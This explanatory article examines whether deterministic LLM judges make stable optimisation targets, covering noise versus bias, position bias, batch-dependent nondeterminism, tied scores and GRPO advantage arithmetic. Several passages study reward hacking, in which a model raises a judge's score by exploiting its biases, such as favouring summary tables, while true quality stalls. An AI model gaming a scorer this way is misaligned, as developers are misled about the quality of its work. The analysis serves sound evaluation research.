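# Deterministic scoring as a reward signal: is a judge that gives the same score every time a stable target for optimisation?

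## What does it mean to optimise against a judge's scores?

Language models produce far more text than people have time to mark, so developers automate much of the marking. A judge here is any automated procedure that scores a model's output, such as an answer, a summary or a piece of code. Some developers use the scores only to compare systems. Many also train the model on them, rewrite its instructions to raise them, or use them to choose which of several outputs a user will see. The score then becomes a proxy score, a number that stands in for true quality and that some procedure optimises.

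Many judges are language models, which may give the same essay a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next. Engineers can suppress most of that variation. A deterministic judge, which always returns the same score for the same input, seems to be a more reliable target for optimisation. How much more reliable depends on how much of the judge's error comes from this variation.

### Programs, reward models and prompted models

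The simplest judge is a program. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used rules to train R1-Zero, a reasoning model. The model had to put its final answer to a maths problem in a specified place, such as a box, so that a program could check it. A separate rule rewarded the model for writing its reasoning between prescribed tags, and the two rewards carried equal weight. This kind of checker always gives the same answer the same score, but it only works for tasks whose answers a program can recognise.

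Reward models can score any text. Developers typically train a neural network on pairs of outputs to the same question, one marked as better, until it gives the better one the higher score. After training, its score for a given text barely changes between runs. But the network learns its standards from examples, so it can learn wrong ones. DeepSeek's team kept neural reward models out of R1-Zero's training because it had found them open to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting the scorer's errors instead of doing the task better.

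An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to mark an output, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), for instance, two small open models received an instruction and a response and returned a whole number from 0 to 100, on a scale with a description for each band. Judges like this can mark creative writing or medical advice, which nobody knows how to check with a program. These are also the judges whose scores usually vary, because a language model picks each word at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Lail and Markham (2026) point out in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* that at any temperature above zero, the judge defines a distribution over possible scores, and each call draws one score from it.

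A single project can use both rule-based rewards and reward models. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek trained the full R1 model on rule-based rewards and added reward models for helpfulness and safety in a later stage.

### Three ways to use the scores

Policy optimisation changes the model's weights so that its outputs score higher. (Researchers call the model under training a policy.) A common method is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One step goes as follows. The current model writes a group of outputs to the same question, 64 of them in that work. The judge scores each one. The algorithm then converts each score *r* into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group:

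advantage = (*r* − mean of the group's scores) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's scores)

An output that scores above the group mean has a positive advantage, so the update makes its words more probable, while outputs below the mean become less probable. *OR Else* (2026) notes that implementations add a small constant to the denominator of the advantage to avoid dividing by zero when all the scores in a group are identical. A penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from a reference model's, limits the change. The updated model then writes a new group, and the cycle repeats.

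DeepSeekMath's judge was a reward model, but the formula works with any scores. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the version in which the judge is a program that gives 1 to an output that matches the reference answer and 0 to any other. If 16 of 64 outputs receive a 1, each of those 16 has an advantage of about 1.7. If only one output receives a 1, its advantage is about 7.9, because the standard deviation is smaller. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a side effect of the normalisation, which produces larger advantages for questions that nearly every output gets right or nearly every output gets wrong. The arithmetic is the same when the only 1 goes to a false positive, a bad output that the judge accepts.

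Prompt optimisation searches for better instructions without changing the model's weights. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a prompt optimiser of the same name, which starts from a short seed prompt and divides the available examples into a feedback set and a selection set. In each round, GEPA takes a promising prompt from its pool and runs it on a small batch of feedback examples. The judge returns scores and, where it can, comments such as a compiler's error messages. A language model uses the transcripts, scores and comments to propose a revised prompt, which GEPA runs on the same batch. If the average score rises, the revision joins the pool and GEPA scores it on the whole selection set. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the selection set. The judge's scores therefore determine both which revisions join the pool, based on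 only a few examples, and which prompt is finally chosen.

In best-of-*n*, the model writes *n* outputs, the judge scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score, without changing the model's weights or prompt. Lail and Markham's experiments use this setup with *n* = 4. An LLM judge scores each of four responses from 1 to 10, and a trial counts as a success only if the correct response scores higher than each of the other three.

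*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares the three methods by what they leave behind. Training leaves new weights, which are hard to interpret. Prompt optimisation leaves a text that anyone can read, but a small edit can have unforeseen effects, and a bad instruction affects every later input. Best-of-*n* may leave only the scorer and the selection procedure, but even a single round can favour outputs that the judge overrates, without any learning.

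### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write an LLM judge's score as a sum of three terms, and the same sum serves for any judge:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is systematic error that recurs whenever the output or the question has a particular property, such as a certain length, keyword or format. Noise is random error that changes from run to run and does not depend on the content. True quality is an idealisation that nobody observes directly, so researchers approximate it with an independent measure that is not used in the optimisation, such as expert ratings.

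*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) reports a clear case of bias. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 marked constructed science answers against ten-point checklists for which the correct verdicts were already known. It gave credit for missing points 10.4% of the time and denied credit for points that were present 0.1% of the time. Almost all the errors favoured the answer, and an answer that leaves out more points has more chances to receive undeserved credit.

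A judge's bias is harmless if it adds the same constant to every output's score. Wahi observes that this leaves the ranking unchanged, so best-of-*n* picks the same output. It doesn't affect GRPO either, because subtracting the group mean removes the constant. A bias causes problems only if it differs between the outputs being compared. It becomes an exploitable error when it favours an output and the optimiser can learn to trigger it.

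A deterministic judge eliminates the noise term but leaves the bias term unchanged. Repeatability is how consistently a judge gives the same score to the same input on repeated runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) studies it by giving a fixed judge identical responses under nominally identical conditions and checking whether its verdict changes. Validity is how well the score tracks the quality it is meant to measure. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) describe the extreme case of a judge that always picks the first of two answers, which would be perfectly repeatable but useless. Two of the judges they tested showed a milder form of this problem, with test–retest reliability above 0.95 and position bias above 0.10. That level of position bias means that answers in one of the two slots won more than 60% of the time when every pair appeared in both orders.

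Repeated runs cannot reveal such a fault. As Zhu argues, running one prompt many times measures only the randomness of word choice, because everything else about the judge stays fixed. Estimating validity requires outside evidence, and the result depends on whose standard that evidence reflects. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers.

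Psychologists worked out long ago how repeatability relates to validity in human tests. They define reliability as the share of the variation in scores that is not measurement noise. Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, gives Charles Spearman's attenuation formula, in which the observed correlation between two measures equals the correlation between their noise-free versions multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Smits, van der Ark and Conijn (2017) state in *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires* that a score's correlation with any criterion therefore cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, and that in practice it is usually much lower.

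The noise-free version of a judge's score is its average over endless repetitions, and that average still contains the bias. For a judge, then, with true quality as the criterion:

validity = (correlation of quality + bias with quality) × √reliability

Suppose a judge has a reliability of 0.64 and its long-run average score correlates at 0.5 with true quality. Its validity ceiling is 0.8, and its actual validity is 0.4. Removing all the noise raises the ceiling to 1.0 and validity to 0.5. That is a real gain, but validity is still half the ceiling.

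The formula also applies to the human ratings that a judge is compared with. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of LLM judges that rate work in different occupations, the average human ratings for each occupation had an estimated reliability of 0.093. If the formula's assumptions hold, even a perfect measure could correlate with those averages at only about 0.30. A judge's low correlation with human ratings may therefore be partly due to noise in the human ratings.

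### Three drafts and two judges

Suppose a model has written three drafts of a report. Their true quality is 6, 5 and 4, and only the worst includes a summary table. Two judges score the drafts. The first has no bias but adds normally distributed noise to every score, with a standard deviation of one point. The second has no noise but always adds three points for a summary table.

| Draft | True quality | How often the noisy judge puts it first | Score from the biased judge | GRPO advantage under the biased judge |
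|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 73% | 6 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 22% | 5 | −1.2 |
| C, with table | 4 | 5% | 7 | +1.2 |

The noisy judge chooses wrongly in more than a quarter of runs, and the drafts it selects have an average true quality of about 5.7. The biased judge selects draft C every time, for an average of 4. Averaging four scores per draft helps the noisy judge, which then puts A first in about 92% of runs, but it doesn't help the biased judge, which gives a draft the same score each time. Under GRPO, the biased judge would push the model towards drafts like C and would not reinforce the best draft.

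Across these three drafts, the noisy judge has a reliability of 0.4, which limits its validity to at most 0.63. Its validity reaches that ceiling because it has no bias. The biased judge has a ceiling of 1 but a validity of −0.5.

If the bonus were one point instead of three, draft C would score 5 and the biased judge would outperform the noisy one by selecting A on every run. Noise can also be worse than in this example. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), three rounds of scoring the same eight outputs agreed on the highest-scoring output for only 41% of tables. Which judge is better depends on how large the bias is relative to the differences in quality among the outputs, and training keeps changing those outputs.

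### What "stable" can mean

People who call a deterministic judge a stable target may mean any of three things. The most literal is that the judge gives the same draft the same score every time.

They may instead mean that the scoring rule stays the same over time. A judge can give identical scores all day and still change when its provider replaces the underlying model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats this as a change of instrument, and the judges it compares include four releases of one model family, from MiniMax-M2 to MiniMax-M2.7. A noisy judge, on the other hand, can follow the same rule for years. Developers don't always want the rule to stay the same. DeepSeekMath warns that an old reward model may no longer suffice as the policy improves, and tests a variant of GRPO that continually retrains the reward model on the policy's latest outputs, with 10%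 of older data mixed in. Wahi treats adapting to a fixed evaluator as a different problem from adapting to one that developers repair along the way.

The most demanding sense is that the score keeps tracking quality as the outputs change. Neither of the other properties guarantees this. In several of Wang and colleagues' training runs, which used a judge with a deliberately added bias, the proxy score kept rising while the score without the bias levelled off or fell. A check before training might not have revealed the problem. Suppose a judge's only error is to favour summary tables, and the model puts one in one draft out of a thousand. A sample of a hundred drafts has about a nine-in-ten chance of containing no table, in which case the judge's scores would match true quality exactly. After enough training on those scores, most drafts might have a table.

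## How repeatable are LLM judges, and what does repeatability cost?

Even at temperature 0, many LLM judges fall slightly short of giving the same draft the same score on every run. At that setting, a language model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), a method called greedy decoding. No step involves chance, so the judge should be deterministic. The cause of the remaining variation has little to do with language.

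### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same score

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but adding the 0.1 after the subtraction gives 0.1. In another example, adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals. A language model performs an enormous number of such sums for every token it writes.

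The operations that a model needs for writing text add their numbers in a fixed order, but which order they use depends on how many requests the server is handling together. Thinking Machines found that a common explanation for varying results, that a graphics processor's cores finish in an unpredictable order and so add up partial sums in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for text generation. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on one processor gave results identical to the last bit.

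A server groups requests from many users into a batch because processing them together is more efficient. Small programs called kernels carry out each operation on the whole batch. When the batch is large, a kernel can assign each core a complete sum. When the batch is small, that would leave cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and combines the results. The two methods round differently. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the user neither sees nor controls, so the same essay may get slightly different token probabilities at different times. The most probable token usually stays the same, but if two tokens are nearly tied, their order may switch, and the model then continues from a different token.

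Thinking Machines asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 distinct texts of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

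If the model were judging an essay, eighty different texts would not mean eighty different scores, since most changes of wording don't affect the score. But a judge that writes a page of reasoning before giving a number has hundreds of points at which its output can diverge, and a different argument may lead to a different number. A judge that returns only a number can diverge at one point, and only if two numbers are almost equally probable.

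Batch-invariant kernels solve this by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones) all need them. For matrix multiplication, the engineers used one fixed configuration for every batch, which was about 20% slower than the standard library. Attention over a long text is harder, because the kernel has to split the work to run at a reasonable speed. In ordinary kernels, the number of pieces depends on the load. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of each piece instead, so the order of the sum depends only on the text. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

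The deterministic software was slower. On one processor, an 8-billion-parameter model needed 26 seconds to write 1,000 short outputs with the default software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after improvements to the attention kernel. The improved version took about 60% longer than the default, though its code had not yet been seriously optimised. Even with deterministic software, the same request may give a different result on other hardware or a later software version. Developers who use a judge through a provider's API can't install their own kernels, so they depend on the provider's numerics.

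### How much scores vary on repeated runs

At temperature 0, some models' scores still vary much more than others'. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three LLM judges mark 15 essays from a mock Thai bar examination, from 0 to 10 in half points, for *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*. Each judge received the question, the official grading rules, a model answer and the candidate's essay. It marked every essay three times at temperature 0, with a different seed each time. A seed sets the starting point of a random number generator, and should make no difference at temperature 0 because decoding is greedy. The team measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

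Across repeated runs, Claude 4.6 Opus reached an alpha of 0.998, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.945 and GPT-5.4 Pro 0.877. The standard deviation between runs on the same essay averaged 0.00, 0.25 and 0.39 points respectively, and reached 1.16 on one essay scored by GPT-5.4 Pro. Fifteen essays are a small sample, but a standard deviation of 0.39 points is large enough to reverse the order of two essays half a point apart, which is the kind of difference best-of-*n* often has to detect. The three models agreed less with one another, with an alpha of 0.77, than any of them did with itself.

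A judge's verdicts vary more when it samples its tokens. *The Coin Flip Judge?* ran two small OpenAI models at temperature 1, the default setting, and had each compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the 50 verdicts differed from the most common one, a share called the flip rate. The flips were concentrated in some of the questions. The median flip rate was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but about 28% of questions had a rate above 20%. The author chose answers of similar quality, so a judge should be more consistent when comparing a good answer with a bad one.

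The order of the two answers was random from trial to trial, so the flip rate mixes sampling noise with the effect of order. A deterministic judge that always chose the first answer would pick each of the two about half the time and would appear to choose at random. With ten repeats of the comparisons at temperature 0, the flip rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%, but one question still had a rate of 50%. The paper attributes the remaining flips to numerical effects such as those of batching, but some may just as well be due to order.

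Scores for single answers avoid that problem, but they also varied. On a scale from 1 to 10, repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 points. The reliability of a single score, as defined in the previous section, was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. By Spearman's formula, the validity of a single score is therefore at most about 0.76 and 0.88, respectively.

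*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compares this noise with other kinds of disagreement in a much larger experiment. Sunkavalli registered his hypotheses before collecting data, then had 12 judges from four providers mark 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on its scale from 0 to 1,000. A second set held 1,400 essays in English. Each judge marked each essay three times at temperature 0.7. The variation in the ENEM scores broke down as follows.

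| Source of variation in the scores | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7% |
| Severity: some judges mark lower than others on average | 16.7% |
| Disagreement between judges about particular essays | 14.3% |
| Repeated runs of the same judge on the same essay | 7.8% |
| Essay topic, and judges' different reactions to it | 4.5% |

Sampling and numerics both contribute to the 7.8%. To separate them, Sunkavalli had 125 of the essays marked again at temperature 0. He had registered this test for six judges and later extended it to eleven. Sampling accounted for between 38% and 100% of the run-to-run variance, depending on the judge. One judge became fully deterministic at temperature 0, but another kept more than half of its variance.

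Temperature hardly affected how severely the judges marked. Between temperatures of 0 and 0.7, no judge's average mark moved by more than 9 points out of 1,000, whereas the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart.

Severity is the least worrying entry in the table for an optimiser that uses a single judge, because a constant added to every score cancels out. The 14.3% entry, which is almost twice as large as the variation between runs, is more worrying. It covers cases in which one judge rates a particular essay higher than the other judges do, after allowing for each judge's general severity. Some of those ratings may be right and the other judges wrong, but any error in them repeats on every run.

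### The same judge with another order, wording or version

Rerunning a judge on identical input also does not show how it reacts to changes that should not matter, such as swapping the order of two answers or rephrasing an instruction.

Order is the best-studied of these. The previous section mentioned judges with high repeatability and strong position bias. These were Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both at temperature 0. Qwen had a test–retest reliability of 0.992 and chose one slot about 69% of the time. Gemini had a reliability of 0.988 and chose one slot about 62% of the time. But Norman and colleagues measured almost no position bias in Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6.

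On harder material, judges' verdicts tend to depend more on the order of the answers, while their repeatability falls only slightly. Across the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for consistency, average test–retest reliability was 0.943 on MT-Bench, a set of chat answers, and 0.911 on JudgeBench, whose maths, coding and writing items have objectively correct labels. The median share of verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share rose from 8% to 25%, though it fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

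If such reversals came from sampling, a lower temperature would reduce them. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions, had a judge compare all 15 pairs for each question in both orders, and counted the pairs whose two verdicts were inconsistent. In the harder half of the benchmark, all six answers came from one model, which makes them about as similar as the outputs in a GRPO group.

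| Judge (harder set) | Inconsistent pairs at temperature 0.1 | at 0.5 | at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9% | 37.9% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 40.5% | 40.9% | 41.5% |

Going from nearly greedy decoding to fairly free sampling changed almost nothing. A calibration exercise in the same paper suggests why. After judging 800 pairs 20 times each, the authors concluded that a single verdict has at least a 97% chance of matching the judge's most common verdict for that input. Each pair involves two verdicts, so if that holds for these two models, sampling noise could disturb at most about 6% of the pairs. The other inconsistencies, more than 30% of all pairs, would be a stable response to the order. The test covers only two models from one family and did not include temperature 0, but nothing in the trend suggests a sudden drop there.

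Stronger judges are more consistent, but not perfectly so. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent of the 13 general-purpose models that Feng and colleagues compared. It was still inconsistent on 7% of pairs when the answers came from models of different ability, and on 25% when they all came from one model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* ran its judges at temperature 0.1, and MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places.

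Changing the wording of a prompt has similar effects. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, even though each majority came from 20 trials. Sunkavalli paraphrased his marking instructions and checked whether the judges kept their order from harshest to most lenient. They largely did in Portuguese, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but less so in English, where it was 0.56.

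Developers usually write the judge's prompt once and leave it alone, so an optimiser never encounters this instability, but the choice of wording still affects the reward in a way that is harder to see. Suppose a judge prefers answer A under one wording and answer B under another that means the same. Fixing the wording fixes the verdict, but the preference for A then depends on an accident of phrasing, and optimisation will reinforce it just as it would a real difference in quality. Some of this may be avoidable. When Feng and colleagues had judges write a rubric once for each question and apply it to every pair of answers, inconsistency fell by 16%. They take this as a sign that judges otherwise shift their criteria from one pair to the next.

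Developers have less control over the model itself. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges on identical essays. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average mark by 133 points out of 1,000, and replacing Amazon's Nova Lite with Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. The smallest shift, between two versions of Claude Opus, was 19 points, which is still more than chance would explain. All the judges ran on one platform, so the shifts may partly reflect changes in the serving software. A twelfth judge, Sonnet 4, became unavailable halfway through the study when its provider classed it as a legacy model, and it never marked the English essays.

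Other upgrades make little difference. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that accuracy differed by at most 2.2 percentage points between neighbouring MiniMax releases, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This is partly compatible with Sunkavalli's results, because accuracy in the MiniMax comparisons mostly meant choosing the better of two answers, and a judge that becomes equally harsh on both still chooses the same one. But in Sunkavalli's data, agreement with human marks also changed in four of the five comparisons, so the judges differed in more than severity.

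The effect of a new judge version on an optimisation run depends on which scores the algorithm compares. GRPO compares outputs that the judge scored at the same moment, so a uniform shift in severity cancels out. But a prompt optimiser such as GEPA keeps a pool of prompts with scores from earlier rounds. If its best prompt averages 640 points, the provider then makes the judge 133 points harsher, and the next prompt is truly 20 points better, the new prompt will score 527 and appear 113 points worse.

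### What greedy decoding throws away

Greedy decoding loses information even when the numerics are perfect. Before a judge writes its score, it assigns a probability to each possible score, perhaps 50% to a 7 and 45% to an 8. Greedy decoding returns the mode of this distribution, 7, and discards the rest. The alternative is to return the mean, which weights each possible score by its probability.

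*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mean of a judge's score distribution with its mode, the most likely score. It tested four judges (GPT-4o and three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters) on pairs of answers, one of which people had preferred. A method earned a full point for favouring the preferred answer and half a point for a tie. Across benchmarks, prompts and ways of asking, the mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 cases.

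Ties explain most of the difference. When the judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, the most probable score was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs under GPT-4o and 35% under Llama-3.1-8B. In those tied pairs, the mean score was higher for the preferred answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama, compared with 50% for random guessing. Greedy decoding therefore discarded information about which answer was better. Multiplying the share of ties by the improvement over chance gives an expected gain of about 3.7 percentage points for GPT-4o and 6.7 for Llama. The actual gains were 4.0 (from 84.0% to 88.0%) and 7.1 (from 72.2% to 79.3%).

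A finer scale did not consistently reduce ties. With 99 possible scores instead of nine, the share of ties under greedy decoding fell to 24% for Llama but rose to 20% for GPT-4o, presumably because models tend to output the same few numbers.

The mean is also deterministic when the numerics are fixed, because it is calculated from token probabilities the model has already produced, with no random draw. When the numerics vary slightly, the mean may be steadier than the greedy score. If a 7 and an 8 have almost equal probabilities, a tiny rounding difference can move the greedy score by a whole point but the mean by only a tiny fraction of a point.

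Norman and colleagues note that most providers in their study did not give users access to token probabilities. Without them, a developer can still estimate the mean score by averaging several sampled scores, but that takes more calls and brings back some noise.

Written reasoning can hide a judge's uncertainty. Once the judge has written out its reasoning, the score is almost settled, so the distribution over scores narrows. On the nine-point scale, GPT-4o's distribution had a typical standard deviation of about 0.8 points without reasoning and 0.3 with it. The judge may still be uncertain, since an equally plausible line of reasoning might have led to another score, but the probabilities at the final token no longer show that. For Llama, dropping the reasoning raised the accuracy of the mean from 72.7% to 79.3%. These were 2024 models that wrote only brief explanations, and the result may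 not carry over to current judges with extensive training in reasoning. In the same experiments, the smaller models mostly needed their explanations when they had to name the better of two answers directly.

Scores sampled at temperature 1 scatter around the mean of the judge's score distribution, so their average approaches that mean as more are drawn. At temperature 0, the judge returns the most likely score, the mode, every time. This removes the scatter, but the mode is a coarser measure than the mean, and using it can enlarge a slight bias into a constant error.

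### When every output gets the same score

Tied scores are a minor inconvenience when ranking systems, but in training they can remove the learning signal altogether. For example, if 7 is the most probable score for all four outputs in a GRPO group, a judge that returns only the most probable score gives them the same reward, even though the rest of the distribution differs.

| Output | Probability of 6 / 7 / 8 | Greedy score | Advantage | Mean score | Advantage |
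|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% / 50% / 45% | 7 | 0 | 7.4 | +1.37 |
| B | 20% / 50% / 30% | 7 | 0 | 7.1 | +0.34 |
| C | 30% / 50% / 20% | 7 | 0 | 6.9 | −0.34 |
| D | 45% / 50% / 5% | 7 | 0 | 6.6 | −1.37 |

Under greedy decoding, every score equals the group's average, so all four advantages are exactly 0. The judge's scores then have no effect on the update, and only the KL penalty, if there is one, still acts. The developer still has to generate and judge all four outputs. Training on mean scores from the same judge makes output A more probable and output D less probable.

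The example also shows a risk of dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. A spread of 0.8 points produces advantages as large as a spread of 8 points in the same proportions, so if the judge's small score differences are wrong, they mislead the policy as much as large ones would. With GPT-4o as the judge, the mean was still wrong on more than a quarter of the pairs that greedy decoding left tied.

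Some judges produce ties by using very little of their scale. In the Thai study, Claude Haiku 4.5 could give any half point from 0 to 10, yet all of its 15 marks were either 3.5 or 7.5. Its written justifications were coherent legal analyses, and Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that the fault lay in its use of the scale and not in its reasoning. How much a two-valued judge can teach depends on how often each value comes up. If a share *p* of the policy's outputs earns the higher score, the chance that a group of *n* independent outputs is completely tied is

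*p*ⁿ + (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For groups of four, the chance of a complete tie is 12.5% when half of the outputs earn the higher mark and about 66% when nine in ten do. The signal therefore weakens as the policy improves, even though outputs that earn the higher mark may still differ a great deal in quality. In groups of 64, with nine in ten outputs still earning the higher mark, a complete tie occurs about once in 850 groups, but each group needs 16 times as many outputs and judgements.

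Scores can saturate on a finer scale too. The answers in *The Coin Flip Judge?* averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which leaves little room to score a better answer higher. Saturation also affects prompt optimisation. If the judge already gives every output in GEPA's small batch a 9, a revision that improves the outputs, but none by a full point, leaves the average unchanged, and GEPA rejects it. When scores tie, best-of-*n* has to use an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first output.

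The extreme case is a judge that gives the same score *c* to everything. It is perfectly repeatable, and a short lemma shows that it is useless for policy optimisation. Write π(*y*) for the probability that the policy produces output *y*. The expected score is the sum of *c* × π(*y*) over all outputs. Because probabilities add up to 1, that sum equals *c* whatever the policy does:

gradient of expected score = *c* × gradient of Σ π(*y*) = *c* × gradient of 1 = 0

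No change to the model's weights raises the score, so the algorithm has no basis for updating them. The lemma applies to each question separately, so a judge may distinguish outputs very well on most questions and still provide no training signal on those where all of the policy's outputs get the same score.

Between a constant judge and a discriminating one, the signal grows with the spread of the scores. For any judge, a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) gives a limit:

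size of the gradient ≤ standard deviation of the scores × typical sensitivity of the policy

The standard deviation here measures how much the scores vary across the policy's own outputs to one question. Sensitivity is how strongly the log-probabilities of those outputs respond to changes in the weights, taken as a root mean square. If the scores barely vary, the gradient must be small.

Razin and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, develop this into a theory of reward models. Researchers usually rate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the better output the higher score. Razin and colleagues prove that if a reward model's scores vary little over the outputs a policy tends to produce, the policy learns extremely slowly, even when the reward model ranks every pair correctly. A less accurate reward model with more widely spread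 scores can then raise true quality faster. The best reward model also depends on the policy, since a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's outputs and nearly identical scores to another's. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory.

GRPO avoids part of this problem because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which restores the scale when scores are close together. A judge that gives 0.501 to good outputs and 0.499 to bad ones can therefore still train a policy. But greedy decoding on a short scale effectively rounds scores. If this judge's scores were rounded to one decimal place, every output would get 0.5, which leaves no difference to rescale.

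Spread in the scores helps only if it comes from differences between the outputs. If a judge gave every output the same score, adding a random number to each score would break the ties and give GRPO advantages of normal size. But the expected update would still be zero, because each output would be as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, whatever its quality.

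## Does random scoring noise harm optimisation?

Random noise harms policy training less than its size suggests, because each update averages over many scores and the errors largely cancel. It harms prompt search more, because prompt search keeps the highest-scoring candidate, and the highest of several noisy scores is usually above that candidate's true score.

### Why the average update survives

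A policy update adds up one contribution from each output. The contribution is the output's score multiplied by *g*, the direction in which the weights would have to change to make that output more probable. Suppose the judge returns *s* + ε, where *s* is its average score for the output over endless repetitions and ε is the noise on one run. Writing E for an average over outputs and runs, the expected update is

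E[(*s* + ε) × *g*] = E[*s* × *g*] + E[ε × *g*] = E[*s* × *g*]

The noise term vanishes because *g* depends only on the output, and for any given output the noise averages to zero. Noise from rerunning a judge always averages to zero, since *s* is defined as the judge's long-run average score for that output. Any bias in the judge is part of *s*, so the policy still learns it.

Random scoring noise makes individual updates more erratic. If scores vary as much between runs as between outputs, an update needs roughly twice as many outputs to be as precise as it would be without the noise. The general factor is about 1 ÷ reliability. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports a reliability of 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini, which would mean about 1.7 times as many outputs. The factor is probably higher within a GRPO group, because outputs for one question differ less in quality than outputs for different questions.

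GRPO adds a complication, because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores it sees, and noise inflates that number. In a large group, an output's average advantage becomes

noisy advantage = clean advantage × σₛ ÷ √(σₛ² + σ_ε²)

where σₛ is the standard deviation of the long-run scores and σ_ε that of the noise. The multiplier is the square root of the reliability, as in Spearman's formula. When signal and noise have equal variance it is 1 ÷ √2, so about 0.71 of the signal remains. Shrinkage that was the same for every question would act like a lower learning rate, which a developer could simply raise. But it isn't the same. If the outputs to some question differ by only a quarter as much as the noise does, about 0.24 of the signal remains, while the advantages in that group are as large as in any other.

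### Pass/fail judges and the factor J

Many judges used in training return only 1 or 0. Their errors can't average zero for a given output, since a correct output can only lose by an error and an incorrect one can only gain. The effect on the gradient is similar all the same. Let FP be the share of bad outputs that the judge accepts and FN the share of good outputs that it rejects, and suppose that errors strike at random within each class. A good output then scores 1 − FN on average and a bad one FP. The gap between them is

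*J* = 1 − FP − FN

and the average score of any output is FP plus *J* if the output is correct. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant FP, which leaves the clean signal multiplied by *J*. A judge that accepts 10% of bad outputs and rejects 20% of good ones has a *J* of 0.7. A judge that tosses a coin has a *J* of 0, and one that is wrong more often than a coin has a negative *J*.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the factor again. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that noise shrinks the gradient, multiplying it by *J* times the ratio of the clean to the noisy standard deviation. For the judge with a *J* of 0.7, their formula gives the following:

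| Outputs that are correct | Outputs that the judge accepts | Signal left under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 70% |
| 10% | 17% | 56% |
| 1% | 10.7% | 23% |
| 99% | 79.3% | 17% |

Random errors therefore do the most harm on questions that the policy almost always gets wrong or almost always gets right. When only 1% of outputs are correct, about 92% of the outputs this judge accepts are wrong.

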